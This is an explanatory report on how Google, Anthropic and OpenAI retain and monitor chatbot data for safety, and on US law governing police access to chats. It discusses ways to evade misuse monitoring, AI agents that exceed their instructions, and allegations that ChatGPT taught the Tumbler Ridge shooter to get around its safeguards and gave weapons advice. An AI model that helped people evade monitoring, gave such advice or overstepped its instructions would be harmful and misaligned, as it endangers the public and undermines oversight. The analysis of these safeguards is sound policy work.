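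Under the old rule, Google would have stored the chat with the account until 4 December. The demand would have arrived 16 days too late, unless Google had kept a copy for another reason. Under the new rule, the chat stays with the account until about 1 February 2027, so Google still has it when the demand arrives. Google lists responding to legal process and enforceable government requests in its notice as reasons it processes Gemini data.

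A temporary chat doesn't appear in the history, so the tenant may have no copy to hand over, which could leave Google as the only source. The tenant also apparently has nothing to delete before February. An ordinary chat can be deleted at any time, but Google doesn't say in the notice how long it then takes to erase the data and refers users to another page. Users can't tell from the notice alone whether using a temporary chat or deleting an ordinary one would leave Google with a copy for less time.

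If a reviewer opened the temporary chat before it expired, a copy could last until late 2029 or later, depending on when the three years begin. The copy might no longer be linked to the tenant's account, in which case a demand for that account's records might not produce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic would also have had the chat on 20 December. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, though both may keep some for longer. If the demand had arrived on 10 January, those standard periods would have ended, but Google would still have had the text. Google's retention period was by far the shortest of the three until November and is now the longest.

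The effect is larger for people who use temporary chats regularly. Someone who has one a day used to have about three stored at any time, and would now have about 60. A single legal demand, data breach or dishonest employee could expose all of them. Investigators and legal opponents also have more time to demand a chat before it is deleted, since few disputes lead to a legal demand within three days of a chat but many could within two months.

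### How much the longer period could help safety

The safety argument for keeping these chats longer is that some misuse unfolds slowly, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its own systems can miss it. Someone planning an attack might ask about obtaining a chemical one week, storing it the next and spreading it a month later. If Google deletes each chat after three days, its systems can't compare the first question with the last.

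With longer storage, Google's staff could also check what a user had asked in previous weeks if police or another company warned them about that person. Google could run an improved classifier over older chats to find abuse that the previous version missed. The company has not said whether it does either with chats stored under the new rule.

The benefit is smaller than the increase from three days to two months suggests, because Google could already keep some data longer to prevent abuse, including chats its systems had flagged. The new period mainly helps with chats that seem harmless until later information makes them suspicious. Such cases may be rare, but they could include some of the most dangerous users, since careful people have a reason to spread out their questions.

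Those people can also spread their questions over several accounts or chatbots, which would make the questions harder for Google to connect, no matter how long it keeps them. Most users with history off presumably have no harmful plans, but they face the extra exposure whether or not the policy helps catch anyone.

Google might have gotten some of the benefit by storing a safety score or a short note about worrying conversations and deleting the rest, much as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. But these records, like Anthropic's safety scores, could outlast the text needed to check them, and they wouldn't help if nothing in the first chat had seemed worth noting.

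Outsiders can calculate the added exposure from the retention periods, but they can't calculate the safety gain because Google has not published how many people use Gemini with history off, how many of their chats human reviewers read, or how often the 72-hour limit caused it to miss serious abuse. It also has not explained why it needs two months when OpenAI and Anthropic set 30 days for similar chats. A count of the cases in which the evidence was between 30 and 60 days old would help show whether the second month of storage is worth keeping.

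## Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its strongest models

Businesses with confidential material can often get better terms than Google's consumers do, the strictest being zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its best models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It began storing all of these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers who had ZDR with its other models.

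Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Fable is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that the rule also covered Claude on other companies' platforms, and that Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days in "almost all cases".

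### Covered Models

The rule applies to models that Anthropic designates as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes them as models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. By early December, the six Covered Models were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. The page mentions capability thresholds but does not list them, so customers can't work out for themselves whether the next model will qualify.

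The rule changed nothing for the tenant's personal account, where Anthropic already stored chats, or for employees who use the ordinary Claude chat on a business plan. Anthropic offers ZDR only for eligible APIs, products that run on a business's API key, and Claude Code on Enterprise plans. The rule therefore mainly affected programmers and companies that had built Claude into their own software.

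According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, these customers can turn on storage for a particular workspace, a separate area within their account, and keep ZDR in their other workspaces. The page also says that ZDR "is not available" in workspaces where Covered Models can be accessed, which seems to mean that older models in those workspaces lose ZDR too. However, a note on the same page says that other models keep their existing settings. Because this is unclear, a cautious customer would keep Covered Models and older models in separate workspaces.

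### The objections

Microsoft sells access to Fable through its cloud service, Foundry. A day after Fable's release, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the new rule, according to a report that PYMNTS cites.

For many companies the difficulty was practical. If Anthropic stores a bank's data, the bank may have to notify its customers, update contracts and check that Anthropic meets the bank's internal storage rules. Some firms handle legal files or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally understood the safety reason but wanted their own staff, who already had clearance, to do any human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that they had objected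 to who would do the review rather than to the review itself.

Anthropic called the rule "essential" in its August risk report but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models.

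Thirteen days later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which customers store the logs themselves and automated systems check them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal. Competition may have hurried the announcement, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, which would be hard to do in 13 days.

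Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications. Companies that sell products built on Claude need separate terms before they can offer ZDR to their customers. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

### What customers could get by early December

The November accounts differ in emphasis. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic Softens Its Data Retention Policy For Mythos And Fable Model Use*, wrote that business customers could now keep prompts and responses "on their own servers". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described a public beta, an early release for customers to try. But on its Covered Models page, which already listed the models from 9 November, Anthropic still said it was "introducing" EFS in phases.

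These accounts can all be true, because some customers could use EFS by early December while 30-day storage was still the default and the beta was open only to eligible organisations. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the access request form, states that filling it in does not guarantee a place. "Their own servers" is also imprecise, since the logs are in storage that the customer rents from a cloud company.

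The beta covered less than Anthropic had planned in September. It worked on the Claude Platform (Anthropic's service for developers), a version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's Bedrock service, and Google Cloud. Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Pogorelec does not list Claude Enterprise, which was in the September plan.

A business that wanted to use Fable 5.2 in early December could therefore have one of three arrangements.

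| Arrangement | Where the text is | Retention period | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | With Anthropic or the cloud company | At least 30 days, presumably from the request | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Temporary ZDR, for eligible customers | Only in records the customer chooses to keep | None at Anthropic | The customer, if it kept a record |
| EFS beta, for eligible customers | In the customer's cloud storage | Not stated | The customer's staff |

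### The case for storing requests

Anthropic mainly argues that some misuse is visible only across several requests, and software cannot compare them if the earlier ones have been deleted. Google may have had a similar reason for storing Gemini chats for longer.

A thief who uses a company's stolen password or access key may send requests that look normal one at a time, and only a change in the pattern of use would reveal the theft. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, can also go beyond what its user wanted through a series of steps that each seem reasonable.

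Storage can also help innocent customers. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic said in June that the data would help it reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that its systems wrongly flag. For example, a question about a weakness in a computer system may look less suspicious if the surrounding requests show that the person is fixing it.

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that safety checks need this context, but disagrees about whether the provider has to store the text. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, who argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. What it remembers might be only a score or a short summary.

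### How strong the evidence is

Pogorelec cites an Anthropic report from September about an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This supports the claim that some attacks last longer than a single request, but it does not show how many such attacks a provider would catch by storing logs. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but does not say how many cases it found only by comparing old requests with new ones.

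Storage is useful only for what Anthropic's existing checks miss. The company's real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including that of customers with ZDR, and Fable has additional safeguards in two of the riskiest fields. These checks should stop many openly harmful requests, but without figures on how often they fail, outsiders can't tell how much 30 days of storage adds.

Anthropic argues that the data must last for "a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security points out, does not explain why it chose 30 days. The company already kept ordinary API data for up to 30 days, so it may have extended an existing limit to customers who had been exempt. An attacker who waited 31 days between steps could still avoid having them compared, but the delay would slow the attack.

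The temporary ZDR offer also makes the rule look less essential than Anthropic claimed in August. For at least three months, the company let some customers use its strongest models without the stored logs. Anthropic could limit the risk by choosing customers it trusted, restricting them to internal uses and ending the arrangement if something went wrong. But a trustworthy company can still have its keys stolen, which is one of the main dangers Anthropic cites. It seems to have accepted some extra risk to keep these customers.

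Anthropic says that it did not want the data for training and that it has never trained on business data without explicit permission. The rule would have been a poor way to collect training data, since Anthropic planned to delete nearly all of it after a month and expected to lose business.

### Who can read the stored text

Under the default rule, Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved people can review them, and only through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system flags something as potentially harmful. A log that reviewers cannot alter records each time they open a conversation. Eligible customers can also get audit logs of this access and manage the encryption keys themselves.

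Anthropic made stronger promises in the June version of this page. It said employees could see a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The current version gives "potential harm" only as an example of when review can happen. In June, Anthropic also said that reviewers' tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. It has since removed that sentence, so customers can no longer cite it, though the company may still use the same tools.

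Anthropic has also changed the rules for keeping text beyond 30 days. In June, it could do so if the text was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. The first exception now covers anything Anthropic's automated systems have flagged, although the Covered Models page still refers to an investigation. The difference could matter to a customer whose harmless request is flagged by mistake, because software alone can raise a flag, whereas an investigation suggests that a person has decided to look into something. Neither page gives a deadline for deleting text kept under these exceptions.

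For a business, 30 days is closer to a minimum storage period than a maximum, and it is long enough for a legal demand to arrive.

### Where the data went on Amazon's cloud

Anthropic has changed its description of where data is stored on Amazon's cloud, AWS. In June, it wrote that stored data for Bedrock customers "stays in your AWS environment". Its current page has only "stays in AWS". The first wording suggests that the logs are in the customer's own account, while the second could also describe storage that Amazon controls. Anthropic made the same change to its description of Google's cloud.

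The later wording is probably more accurate for the default rule. If Bedrock customers had already held the logs in their own accounts, EFS would have added little, since its main attraction is storage under the customer's control. Anthropic also writes elsewhere on the same page that the data stays in the "provider's environment". But it refers customers to Amazon's documentation for the details, and the change of wording alone doesn't prove which version is correct.

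Claude Platform on AWS is also easy to confuse with Bedrock. Customers buy Claude Platform on AWS through Amazon, but Anthropic handles their stored data, as it does for direct customers. With Bedrock, the data stays with Amazon. A lawyer or police officer who wanted the text would need to know which service the customer had used before deciding which company to ask.

### How EFS works

EFS changes who holds the logs. Suppose the tenant's landlord is a large property company that has built Fable 5.2 into its staff's software for managing rent disputes and joined the EFS beta through the Claude Platform.

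An employee asks the software how to respond to the tenant. The model answers, and a copy of the question and answer goes to the property company's own cloud storage. According to Anthropic, neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Someone must hold the text briefly before the transfer, but the descriptions of EFS give no duration.

The property company encrypts the logs with its own keys, decides who has access and records who opens them. Anthropic's software can still read the text, which it must do to check it. The keys should let the company see when the software reads the logs and cut off its access, though doing so might also end the company's right to use the model.

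Automated systems then examine what Anthropic calls a "rolling window" of traffic, in which new requests replace the oldest. They look for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and can also detect agents that exceed their instructions. Anthropic has not said how long the window is. Keeping its length secret may make the system harder to evade, but customers need it to know how much text they will store. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs these checks instead of Anthropic.

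If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The property company's security staff can retrieve the alert and look up the text in their own logs. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for log storage and data transfer, and they need staff to handle the alerts. Anthropic quotes praise from Wells Fargo and other large firms that helped design the system, though Help Net Security notes that these buyers were a self-selected group. A small company may have nobody available to investigate a Safety Case at night or on weekends.

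In the September plan, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options, so two customers could both use EFS but have different protections. A business that tells its clients it uses EFS should also tell them which of these options it has turned on.

The system depends on customers to act on what it finds. They have good reason to act when someone has stolen their key or an agent is damaging their systems, but less when the person misusing the model is a senior employee or the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's real-time checks would still apply, but Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what it does if a customer ignores an alert.

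Attacks that involve several customers may also be harder to detect with EFS than with central storage. Anthropic justified the 30-day rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. It does not say whether the automated systems can carry some information from one customer to another. If they cannot, such comparisons are presumably harder when each business keeps its logs in a separate place.

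### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, is similar, but OpenAI learns more about each alert and the customer may have to store less text. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began introducing this version to API customers on 22 September and summarises the technical guide.

Under that system, OpenAI's software saves an exchange only when a classifier flags the request or a sampling rule selects it. The software encrypts the prompt and response and keeps them in the customer's storage for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but not the text. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone.

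EFS appears to cover the customer's traffic more fully. OpenAI's approach leaves less material for a hacker or an opponent in a lawsuit to find, but it could miss an early request that seemed harmless and fell outside the sample. Which method detects more misuse will depend on how much OpenAI samples and how good its classifiers are. OpenAI gave no figures for either when it announced the system.

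OpenAI can also use the alerts it receives to decide whether to act against a customer, who can appeal and may choose to share the relevant text. Anthropic, by contrast, described EFS alerts as going directly to customers. OpenAI's approach is better suited for handling a dishonest customer, but its staff would have to decide without reading the conversation unless the customer provided it.

In August, Gogia said Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence: Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate, while OpenAI wanted to leave that to customers. EFS has removed much of this difference, at least for customers who can get it.

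### Whether this is still zero retention

EFS fits the usual definition of ZDR, which concerns only what the provider stores, but not the plain meaning of "zero data retention", because a copy still exists. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention Now Includes Storing Data* (2026), a machine-written commentary, argues that Anthropic has changed the term's meaning from no storage to storage under the customer's control. Convective makes a similar point about OpenAI and warns businesses that their own retention rules must now cover these records.

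The difference between EFS and the older form of ZDR is small for a customer worried mainly about Anthropic's staff or a breach of Anthropic's systems, but larger for one worried about lawsuits. A business that kept no logs of its own would have had no record of what its employees asked under the older form, but under EFS it has one that others, including its opponents in court, can demand.

Suppose the property company's employee asks Fable 5.2 about the tenant on 1 December 2026, and the tenant sues. On 15 December, the tenant's lawyer asks for everything the company wrote about the dispute. Under the default rule, Anthropic would hold the text until at least 31 December, and the lawyer could try to get it with a subpoena. Under the temporary ZDR arrangement, Anthropic should have nothing to produce. Under EFS, the lawyer would naturally send the demand to the property company.

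Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its announcement who would receive such a demand, but the general rules of US discovery make this fairly clear. A party must produce relevant documents within its control, which normally include files in cloud storage it rents. Once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must also stop deleting relevant records, so it might have to keep some EFS logs well beyond the usual window.

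The police have more choices, because they could go to the property company or to the cloud company that stores its files. The cloud company's ability to supply readable text would depend on how the customer had set up its encryption keys. Anthropic might have only account details and perhaps a copy of the alerts. Since customers can fetch a Safety Case through an API, either Anthropic or a cloud company may hold one for a time. OpenAI's index could help investigators even without the text, because it would show them that a record existed and where to look for it.

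### What confidential computing could add

Both systems still require customers to trust the provider. Anthropic and OpenAI promise that only automated systems read the text, but customers cannot easily confirm this. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes stronger technical guarantees in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

Tetali discusses confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Tetali also discusses remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of exactly which program is running. A system like EFS could combine the two. The customer would approve a particular version of the monitoring program, and the customer's system would release the key to the customer's logs only after checking the signed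 evidence that this version was running. The program could then read the logs inside the protected memory and send out only an alert.

This would reduce the need to trust Anthropic's staff, but customers would still have to trust the chip's maker and would need some way to know that the approved program did what Anthropic said. Attestation can prove that a program has not changed, but a program that sent out too much information from the start would still pass.

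Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. The provider may want to improve its classifiers within hours of discovering a new kind of attack, but a bank may take weeks to approve a new version. If the program starts producing false alarms, engineers may be unable to see the text that caused them. The customer could share it, as OpenAI already allows in appeals, but may not have permission if the text belongs to a client.

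Better hardware would not protect the property company from the tenant's lawyer. The company would still have both the logs and the key, and a court could order it to hand over the text.

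## OpenAI's reports to police and government demands for chats

A provider may give a chat to the police without a court order. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained when the company might do so. If its systems detect that a user is planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

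OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private. Instead, it trained the chatbot to direct these users to crisis lines. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may now get a notice if the teenager shows signs of acute distress, but they do not get access to the chats. Adults can now use OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature to choose a person for the company to notify.

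The two cases differ because a threat to others endangers someone outside the conversation. Privacy alone doesn't explain the distinction, since people may be just as candid about violent thoughts as about suicidal ones.

### Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, at home, and five students and an educator, at the local secondary school. The shooter died at the school, apparently by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

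OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided not to tell the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

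CP24 (2026) reported that the chats had raised concerns about possible violent intentions, but that OpenAI did not say what was in them. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the reviewers could see.

OpenAI's staff may have disagreed about whether to contact Canadian police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to alert the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it is not a neutral source, but OpenAI confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered a referral.

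A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI also found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and it gave that account to the police too.

The second account shows how little a ban can achieve by itself, and later reporting has made this failure look more serious. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The journalist Mark Follman gave a longer account in November in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed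 weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that the chatbot also gave advice about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. Any of those chats after June 2025 were presumably on the second account.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but hard to prove, because the police would have received the report more than seven months before the February attack and would have needed legal grounds to take action that still had an effect by then.

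British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

In the lawsuit, the province can use OpenAI's own abuse review as evidence that the company considered this user dangerous enough to ban. A company that had not reviewed the user's activity would be harder to accuse of ignoring a warning. Other providers might respond to the lawsuit by reporting more users or by monitoring them less closely.

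### How the threshold for reporting changed

In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

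In effect, OpenAI moved from looking for a plan to looking for a risk, and it made its public commitment firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer cases, but by April 2026 it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. Before notifying them, it investigates the more serious cases in greater depth and scores them against structured criteria, which it did not publish in that statement.

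The word "imminent" is still there, but it fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly because the attack came more than seven months after the ban. If OpenAI would report the same chats today, it must either be interpreting the word loosely or have seen something in the chats that seemed more urgent than it turned out to be. Hindsight may also have influenced its answer.

The change, made "several months" before late February, could easily have come before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria but did not apply them to a banned account that met them. The company sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps data from banned accounts, so it may well still have had the text. In the letter, O'Leary promised to reassess the thresholds for automated detection periodically, to catch more banned users who return, and to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, but did not promise to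 recheck old bans.

### What US law lets a provider disclose

The main US law on these disclosures is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers companies that carry people's electronic messages or store and process their data, and forbids them to "knowingly divulge" the contents to anyone, with some exceptions.

The emergency exception lets a provider give contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It does not require the provider to disclose anything, so the decision in June 2025 was up to OpenAI. US law does require providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

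The emergency exception may also help explain why OpenAI's rule refers to imminent harm. A report about violence that might happen in seven months is harder to defend as an emergency. OpenAI could instead rely on the exception for disclosures the user has consented to, since its privacy policy reserves the right to share data to protect people's safety. But a court might not treat acceptance of that policy as consent.

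The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local agency in the United States, so the emergency exception does not clearly cover a report sent directly to Canada's RCMP.

Police can get a warrant for someone else's messages, but the ban generally stops criminal defendants from subpoenaing the provider for them, even when the defendants think the messages would prove their innocence. Didwania (2023), in *A Response to Professor Wexler*, defends this reading against the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues that the Act must allow such subpoenas. Didwania notes that challenges to the ban had so far failed. If the Act covers chatbots, the ban would also be a possible ground for OpenAI's refusal to give the shooter's chats to British Columbia.

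### What police need to compel disclosure

The Act sets different requirements for different kinds of data. OpenAI's policy follows the same general order but is stricter about the text of chats (OpenAI, 2026).

| What investigators want | What the Act requires | What OpenAI requires from US authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account data, such as name, address, session times and payment details | A subpoena | A subpoena, court order or warrant |
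| Other records about the account, but not the text | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant | A subpoena, court order or warrant |
| The text of chats | A warrant, with disputed exceptions | A warrant or its equivalent |
| Any of these in an emergency | No court order, if the provider agrees | An explanation of the danger and of why there is no time for legal process |

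The exceptions for text come from the 1980s. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that on some readings of the Act, the government doesn't need a warrant for content that the user has already opened or that is more than 180 days old. Those readings could leave chatbot conversations almost unprotected, because a user normally reads the answer as soon as it appears. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these rules with a single warrant requirement for all content.

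In practice, large technology companies have insisted on warrants since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution protects the contents of emails. The wording of AI companies' policies still varies. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that xAI, the maker of Grok, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which does not make clear that chats require a warrant. The digital rights group EFF writes that OpenAI explicitly acknowledges the warrant requirement but that Anthropic could be more precise.

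Requests from abroad usually take longer. OpenAI accepts some foreign legal orders directly if US law allows, but otherwise expects foreign police to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Act in 1986 for providers of two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive communications, as email does. A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing. Congress did not then have to consider which category a chatbot fits.

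Pfefferkorn argues that a chatbot provider fits at least one of the Act's two categories of provider, and that prompts and answers are both "contents". For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that data sent between a person's browser and a website is an electronic communication, even with no human at the other end. They have also treated search queries and entries in online forms as contents, and a prompt looks similar. Pfefferkorn also cites Salgado and Pell, who find support in the Act's legislative history for protecting a prompt even though nobody else receives it. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably belong in both categories.

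This argument is stronger for the prompts than for the companies. Courts have held that selling tickets through a website doesn't make an airline an electronic communication service, because it sells flights, not a means of communication. A chatbot company could similarly argue that its users are talking to its product, not sending messages through it.

Providers' data policies complicate protection under the second category. The Act does not protect material held by a remote computing service if the provider is authorised to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. Consumers who leave training on have given OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that authorisation. A California appeals court used similar reasoning against social media companies in July 2024, and *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) warned that the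 ruling had destroyed the Act's protections. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case, so the ruling illustrates the argument but is not settled law. If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, a ChatGPT user who had opted out of training might have a better claim to protection than one who hadn't, and a business customer might have a better claim than either.

The federal government seems to assume that the Act applies. A 2025 warrant application for ChatGPT data cited the Act's sections on both kinds of service without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession but admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from an old template.

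Pervaiz (2026) notes that the same two definitions also help determine the reach of Section 702, a US foreign surveillance law, and of the CLOUD Act, which deals with data that crosses borders.

### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment might protect a chat that the Act doesn't. It forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a search for evidence usually requires a warrant. The amendment may therefore apply when the police demand the text of a chat, but it doesn't normally stop OpenAI from reporting a user on its own initiative, because it doesn't limit private companies.

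Under the third-party doctrine, people may lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that customers had handed over the information voluntarily and taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend this rule to a mobile phone's location records. It reasoned that seven days of such records could reveal a great deal about someone's private life. It also found that the phone's owner had not "shared" them in any ordinary sense, because phones create them automatically and people can hardly live without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow and left open whether police could get a shorter period of data without a warrant.

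The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained two hours of data from Location History, a Google service that users choose to turn on. The Court held, six to three, that this was a search. Writing for five of the six, Justice Elena Kagan rejected the government's argument that users give up their privacy by turning on an optional feature. She reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves such a choice. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and asked whether the majority was giving the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

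Kagan's opinion is quite helpful to chatbot users because it compares Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A saved ChatGPT conversation resembles a document more than a location record does, and it can be more revealing. EFF gives the examples of someone asking how to escape an abusive relationship or how to get abortion pills.

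The government can still argue that a chatbot user deliberately writes each message to a company, whereas a phone reports its location in the background. It can also note that the Court in *Miller* stressed that the customer had exposed the records to the bank's employees, and that the providers' policies warn users that people may read their chats. The defence can answer that email companies also scan messages, and that the court in *Warshak* did not think a provider's ability to read emails removed their protection.

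Some judges have been unsympathetic to users' privacy claims. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon reports. The ruling is useful to prosecutors because a search query is the closest thing to a prompt that courts have considered, but it came before *Chatrie*. In a civil case over ChatGPT logs, Judge Sidney Stein thought that users' privacy interests were weaker because they had given the text to OpenAI voluntarily, according to Common Dreams.

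Legal protection could also depend on how a person uses the chatbot. The panel that Perkins Coie summarised warned that a court might consider a chat less private if it passes through several outside plug-ins. Kagan's opinion is about mobile phones, so a prosecutor could argue that a question typed on a laptop has less protection than the same question typed on a phone, though that distinction would be odd.

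The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that no federal court appeared to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. *Chatrie* makes a ruling in users' favor more likely, but it preserves the rule that police can search without a warrant in a sufficiently urgent emergency.

### The warrant for a ChatGPT user

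The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025, when a court in Maine unsealed it (Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*). Agents from Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. They knew only a username, but the administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared two prompts and the answers.

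The prompts had nothing to do with the crimes. In one, the user asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agents obtained a warrant in September for the account used to enter this prompt around 18 April. The warrant ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, internet addresses and session history, among other things. OpenAI could comply only because it still had the chat five months later.

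In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) reports that OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet and that the government has since arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because the prompts and answers were so specific that they were very unlikely to match anyone else.

The worry is that police will next turn to reverse warrants, in which they start with a clue instead of a suspect and ask a company whose data matches it. If OpenAI can find the one user who asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q, it can presumably find everyone who asked about a particular address in the week before a fire there. That list might include the arsonist, but also a delivery driver and several party guests. OpenAI's policy offers some protection, since it requires authorities to "unambiguously identify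 the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn asks how the company will apply this rule to a prompt that matches many accounts.

Google's experience suggests that government demands for user data can grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant, an order to identify whose phones were near a crime, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices and said it could no longer answer these warrants. Pfefferkorn concludes that if a company keeps data, governments will demand it.

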